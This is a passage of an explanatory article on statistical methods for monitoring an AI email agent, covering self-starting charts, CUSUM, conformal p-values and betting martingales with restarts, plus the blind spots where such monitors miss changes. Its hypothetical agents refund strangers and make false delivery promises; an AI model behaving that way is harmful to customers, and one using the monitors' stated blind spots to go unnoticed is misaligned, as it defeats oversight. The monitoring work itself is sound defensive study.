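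Tran's chart is for short production runs of 30 inspections and is designed to average 30 inspections before a false alarm, counting a run with no alarm as 31. With 25 set-up groups, the true average fell between about 24 and 31 in nine trials out of ten. With 100 groups, it was within about 1% of the target on average. Outliers also caused more false alarms. When 10% of measurements came from a distribution with three times the normal spread, the average dropped to about 27.

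The shop's agent handles 300 emails in a little over seven hours, so collecting enough sessions is easy. An agent with 20 sessions a day would need 15 days. Both operators also have to assume that the set-up sessions were mostly normal. Ebadi and colleagues use estimates that resist outliers, and their chart performed almost as well when a fifth of the set-up data was contaminated. But the contaminated observations in that test differed from the rest in half of their measurements, and a false delivery promise in an otherwise ordinary reply would be much harder to screen out.

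### Charts that start themselves

A self-starting chart merges the two phases. Hawkins proposed one in 1987, according to Chang and Ghafariasl. The chart uses running estimates of the mean and spread in place of the true values, which are not yet known.

The version by Ebadi and colleagues begins with a small historical sample. The software tests each new observation against the current estimates. If the observation passes, the software adds it to the data and updates the estimates. If it fails, the chart raises an alarm. For the mean $\bar{x}$, the update after observation $n$ is

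$$\bar{x}_n = \bar{x}_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - \bar{x}_{n-1}}{n}$$

A shift soon after the start is hard to catch because the shifted scores soon make up much of the chart's mean. Suppose normal scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises every score by 2, too little to fail a 3-sigma test. If the fault begins after five normal sessions, the next five sessions raise the mean by 1, so later faulty sessions are only half as far above it. If the fault begins after 200 normal sessions, five faulty ones raise the mean by only 0.05.

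Ebadi and colleagues measured this effect in simulations, introducing a shift after 20 to 1,000 normal observations. The shift was so large that a chart built with perfect knowledge of normal behaviour would almost always catch it at the first shifted observation. Their chart could take a long time to raise the alarm when the normal period was short, and it reached full speed only after 200 to 300 normal observations. A self-starting chart thus lets the operator begin monitoring earlier, but it gives weak protection at first.

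Many charts also assume that measurements follow a bell curve, which anomaly scores often don't. Li (2017), in *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes*, developed a self-starting chart that doesn't assume any particular shape. It builds on the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which adds up evidence of a change:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

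Here $f_0$ is the density of normal observations and $f_1$ is the density after the change. Observations that fit $f_1$ better than $f_0$ raise the sum, and the others lower it, but never below zero. Without that floor, a long normal period would make the sum very negative, and after a change it would first have to climb back to zero. Since nobody knows $f_1$ in advance, Li estimates it from the observations since the sum was last at zero.

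### Ranking each session among the earlier ones

A method that its authors call conformal controls false alarms without estimating a mean, a spread or a density. It uses only the rank of the newest score among all scores so far. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the anomaly scores of the first $n$ sessions, the conformal p-value of session $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : s_i > s_n\} + \lambda_n \cdot \#\{i \le n : s_i = s_n\}}{n}$$

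The symbol # means "the number of", and $\lambda_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The newest session always ties with itself. If session 200 has the fourth-highest score so far and no other session shares that score, its p-value is $(3 + \lambda)/200$, which lies between 0.015 and 0.02. Strange sessions therefore get small p-values. (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, state the formula with lower scores counted, so for anomaly scores one has to reverse the order.)

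The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the sessions were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under this assumption, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, and the random number spreads each rank evenly over its interval. The p-values are therefore uniform, so 1% of them fall below 0.01 and 50% fall below 0.5. The statistician Vladimir Vovk proved that they are also independent. From the first session onward, the shop knows exactly how normal p-values are distributed, even though it doesn't know how normal scores are distributed.

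### Betting that something has changed

One small p-value is weak evidence of change, since one normal session in a hundred has a p-value below 0.01. The shop can combine the evidence from many sessions by tracking the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the agent has changed. She starts with 1 and stakes all her capital on every session. Each session multiplies her capital by $f(p)$, where $p$ is the session's p-value and $f$ is a function that averages 1 over uniform p-values. The shop raises an alarm when her capital reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false-alarm probability it accepts.

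Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use $f(p) = 0.15\,p^{-0.85}$ in their simulations. It pays out as follows:

| p-value | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm level is 20. If the gambler starts with a capital of 1, two sessions in a row with p = 0.01 raise it to about 56 and set off the alarm. If the second session is instead an ordinary one with p = 0.5, her capital is only about 2.

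Because the bets are fair, her expected capital after every session is exactly 1 as long as nothing has changed. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever getting there, her expected capital would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

This 5% false alarm rate covers the monitor's whole life, whereas a threshold's rate applies to each trajectory separately. But because the betting method judges the whole stream, an alarm is evidence that the agent's sessions have changed and doesn't identify which ones someone at the shop should read. The method will also often miss a single bad session, such as one refund to a thief.

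This method also takes time to learn, because the highest score among $n$ sessions gets a random p-value between 0 and $1/n$. P-values near 0.01 therefore normally require about 100 earlier sessions. In session 10, even the most unusual behaviour gets a p-value between 0 and 0.1, which falls below 0.01 only by chance. Session 1 has no earlier sessions to rank against, so its p-value is entirely random. This p-value alone has a 0.3% probability of raising an alarm, which the 5% limit already includes.

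### Two ways to limit false alarms

The limit on ever raising a false alarm is one of two criteria that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider. They recommend it where false alarms are very disruptive, for example if an alarm shuts the agent down. The other criterion, average run length, is the average number of sessions before a false alarm, and it suits an operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms. At 1,000 emails a day, an average run length of 10,000 means at least ten days on average before a false alarm.

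A monitor can't meet both criteria if its average run length is finite, because it is then certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A monitor with a 95% chance of never raising one has an infinite average run length.

An average can also hide early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm in the first session half of the time, and otherwise after 20,000 sessions, has an average run length of about 10,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas rule this out for their own procedure. If its average run length is at least $\gamma$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ sessions is at most $m/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the shop has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm on its first day.

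### Why a long normal record slows the alarm

The gambler loses money on most normal sessions. Her average capital stays at 1 only because of very rare, enormous winnings, and her typical capital shrinks to about 35% of its value with every session. After 1,000 normal sessions, it is around $10^{-455}$. If the agent then starts misbehaving, she has to recover these losses before she can reach 20. Her capital grows 7.5-fold with each session at p = 0.01, so she would need more than 500 such sessions in a row. Long before then, the new sessions would stop ranking so high, because they would increasingly be ranked against one another.

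Vovk's original method has this problem, and neither choosing a better bet nor spreading the money over several betting functions removes it. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct an example in which the gambler happens to use the exact distribution of the changed behaviour, but the delay still grows in proportion to the time before the change and is at least about 9% of it. If such a change came after 100,000 sessions, or 100 days at the shop, the alarm would come at least about nine days late.

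Their solution is to restart. Instead of one gambler, imagine one for every session. Gambler $k$ receives a share $w_k$ of the initial capital, leaves it untouched until session $k$, and bets from then on. By session $t$ she has

$$w_k \prod_{j=k}^{t} f(p_j)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when any one gambler's capital, or their sum, reaches $1/\alpha$. If the shares add up to at most 1, the gamblers together are still playing a fair game with a starting capital of at most 1, so by the same argument the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. To control the average run length instead, the monitor gives every gambler a full unit and raises the alarm at $\gamma$.

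Each gambler starts with very little because the initial money must be split among an unlimited number of gamblers. With the shares that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas suggest, the gambler who begins at session 1,001 gets about 0.00002 and has to multiply it by about a million. Each session with p = 0.01 multiplies her money by 7.5, so she needs only seven of them. Like Li's CUSUM, the restarted method stops earlier normal sessions from counting against a new change.

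### How long detection takes

The remaining delay depends on how different the new behaviour is. Statisticians measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence that one new session provides against the old behaviour. For behaviour that falls into categories, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of category $c$ before the change and $q_c$ its share afterwards. If 2% of the shop's refunds used to exceed $100 and 10% now do, then

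$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.98} \approx 0.084$$

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that when a change comes after $T$ normal sessions and $T$ is large, the restarted method detects it after about

$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

sessions. For $T = 1{,}000$, this gives about 82 refunds, and for $T = 10{,}000$ about 109. Ten times as much history adds only 27 refunds to the delay. They also prove that no method with the same false alarm guarantee can do better to a first approximation, for changes that come late enough.

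Small changes take far longer to detect. If the share of large refunds rises only from 2% to 3%, the KL divergence is 0.0022 and the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 refunds for $T = 1{,}000$. But the formula only holds when the delay is short compared with $T$. After 3,100 changed refunds, three quarters of the scores in the ranking would come from the new behaviour, so it would no longer look unusual.

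The choice of score also matters, because scoring behaviour can discard evidence of a change but cannot add any. For example, if the monitor scores only reply length, and the agent starts refunding strangers while the distribution of reply lengths stays the same, the KL divergence between the scores before and after the change is zero and the monitor cannot detect it.

The theorem applies to a version of the method that also learns which ranks have recently become more common and bets on those. This matters because the bet $0.15\,p^{-0.85}$ wins only when scores rise. An agent that stops looking up orders before it refunds them makes fewer tool calls, so a score based on tool calls would fall, and with that bet alone the gambler would keep losing.

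Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated the simpler version with the fixed betting function. They drew independent numbers from a bell curve, then moved the curve up by 1.2 standard deviations. For each starting point, they ran 50 streams with $\alpha = 0.05$ and kept watching for five times as long as the normal period.

| Normal observations before the change | Changes detected, with restarts | Median delay, with restarts | Changes detected, without restarts |
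|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | Not detected in most streams | 0% |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 38.5 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 | 0% |

In this test, detecting the change required restarts. The older method, which has none, never raised an alarm, even after 10,000 changed observations. False alarms were rare for both methods. In 1,000 streams of 2,000 normal observations each, the older method raised three and the restarted one raised one.

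The KL divergence for this shift is 0.72, so the formula gives a delay of about 11 observations at $T = 2{,}000$. The simulated delay was three times as long, which is unsurprising for a betting function that doesn't adapt. The experiment therefore supports restarting but doesn't test the learning version in the theorem.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to a new agent. With 250 normal observations, the restarted method missed 72% of the changes even though it had 1,250 more observations in which to find them. Watching for longer would probably not have helped much, because after 250 changed observations half of the ranking consists of changed behaviour, and that share keeps growing.

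### Testing the assumptions on agents

An agent's sessions are less orderly than numbers drawn from a normal distribution. If they aren't exchangeable, the 5% limit no longer holds for the alarms an operator cares about.

*The mix of tasks shifts.* On the Monday after a delivery strike, most of the shop's emails are complaints. The agent handles them correctly, but complaints lead to more tool calls than questions about opening hours, so the scores rise and the monitor raises an alarm even though only the customers' emails have changed. The shop could rank complaints only against other complaints. Factories that make small batches of many products do something similar. Chang and Ghafariasl describe grouping similar products on one chart, or plotting each measurement's difference from its product's target. With five types of email, the shop could treat each type as a separate stream and allow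 each stream a 1% chance of a false alarm, to keep the total at 5%. This raises the alarm level from 20 to 100, but one more session with p = 0.01 is enough to make up the difference. The greater drawback is that each stream needs its own first few hundred sessions.

*Sessions depend on one another.* A customer who gets an unsatisfying answer writes again, and the second session resembles the first. If the first has a p-value of 0.01, the second probably has a similar one. If sessions were independent, two such p-values in a row would occur once in 10,000 pairs of sessions, but with repeat emails they might occur once in a few hundred. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, can depend on one another much more strongly.

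Process engineers face the same problem when they take measurements in quick succession. Chang and Ghafariasl list three remedies. One is to keep only every tenth observation, which makes detection ten times slower and doesn't always work. Another is to forecast each observation from the previous ones with a moving average and chart the forecast errors. If that fails, the third is to use a more general time-series model. These methods might help with a score that drifts over the day, but they suit repeat emails less well because the related sessions may be hours apart, with hundreds of others between them. The shop could instead treat all emails from one customer as a single session.

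*The score changes.* Retraining the detector every night on the sessions so far can break the guarantee even when the agent behaves perfectly. Suppose the score is the distance to the most similar earlier session. If the software recalculates all scores against the current record, every earlier session scores zero because it matches itself. The newest session then ranks as the strangest every time, and the gambler would typically reach 20 within about a dozen sessions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give a similar counterexample and therefore let their method learn only from earlier ranks. The simplest safe choice for the shop is to fix how the score is calculated before the first email.

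*The model is updated.* An alarm is correct when the supplier replaces the language model overnight, but it is more useful if the supplier hasn't told the shop about the change. After a known update, the shop can discard the old scores and start again, but it then has to repeat the learning period. At 1,000 emails a day, this takes less than a day. An agent with 20 sessions a day and an update every two weeks would complete only 280 sessions between updates, so most of its sessions would fall in the learning period, when detection is weakest.

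Restarting the record at an update also hides whatever the update broke. If the new model promises two-day delivery and the old one didn't, comparing sessions from before and after the update could reveal the new promise. A record that begins with the update includes the promise from the start, so it shows no change.

### Changes that come too early, or never

Better statistical methods can't fully remove the difficulty of detecting early changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider methods that keep their false alarm guarantee for every kind of normal behaviour. They prove that if the number of normal sessions before the change is fixed, no such method can reliably detect every change, no matter how long it runs.

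To see why, suppose the shop's agent behaves well for ten sessions, and every later session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a refund to a stranger. A second agent has had this fault from the start. Because it never changes, the monitor is allowed at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm on it. But in 99% of cases, the second agent's first ten sessions contain no faulty refund either, and the monitor then can't tell the two records apart. It therefore has at most a 6% chance of ever detecting the first agent's change. Waiting longer doesn't raise this limit, because it only adds sessions from after the change. With 1,000 good sessions before the change instead of ten, the same argument gives a limit of 68%.

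Larger changes are easier to detect. But if the new behaviour consists only of things the agent already did occasionally, no fixed number of normal sessions guarantees detection.

If the fault is present from the first session, there is no change to detect. Suppose the agent has promised two-day delivery in one reply out of five since its first email. Its sessions are then exchangeable, meaning that any order of promises and correct replies is as likely as any other. The p-values are uniform, as they would be for a faultless agent, so the guarantee that limits the shop's false alarms also gives the monitor at least a 95% probability of raising no alarm here.

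A better score wouldn't help. Suppose the score is 1 for every reply with the false promise and 0 for every other. If the agent started making the promise after ten clean days, the first few promises would rank above 10,000 earlier sessions, and the restarted method would probably raise an alarm within a few dozen emails. If the agent made the promise from the first day, each new promise would tie with all the earlier ones, and the gambler would gain nothing on average. Both agents mislead the same share of customers. To catch the second agent, the shop has to compare its replies with something other than its own earlier replies, such as the delivery page.
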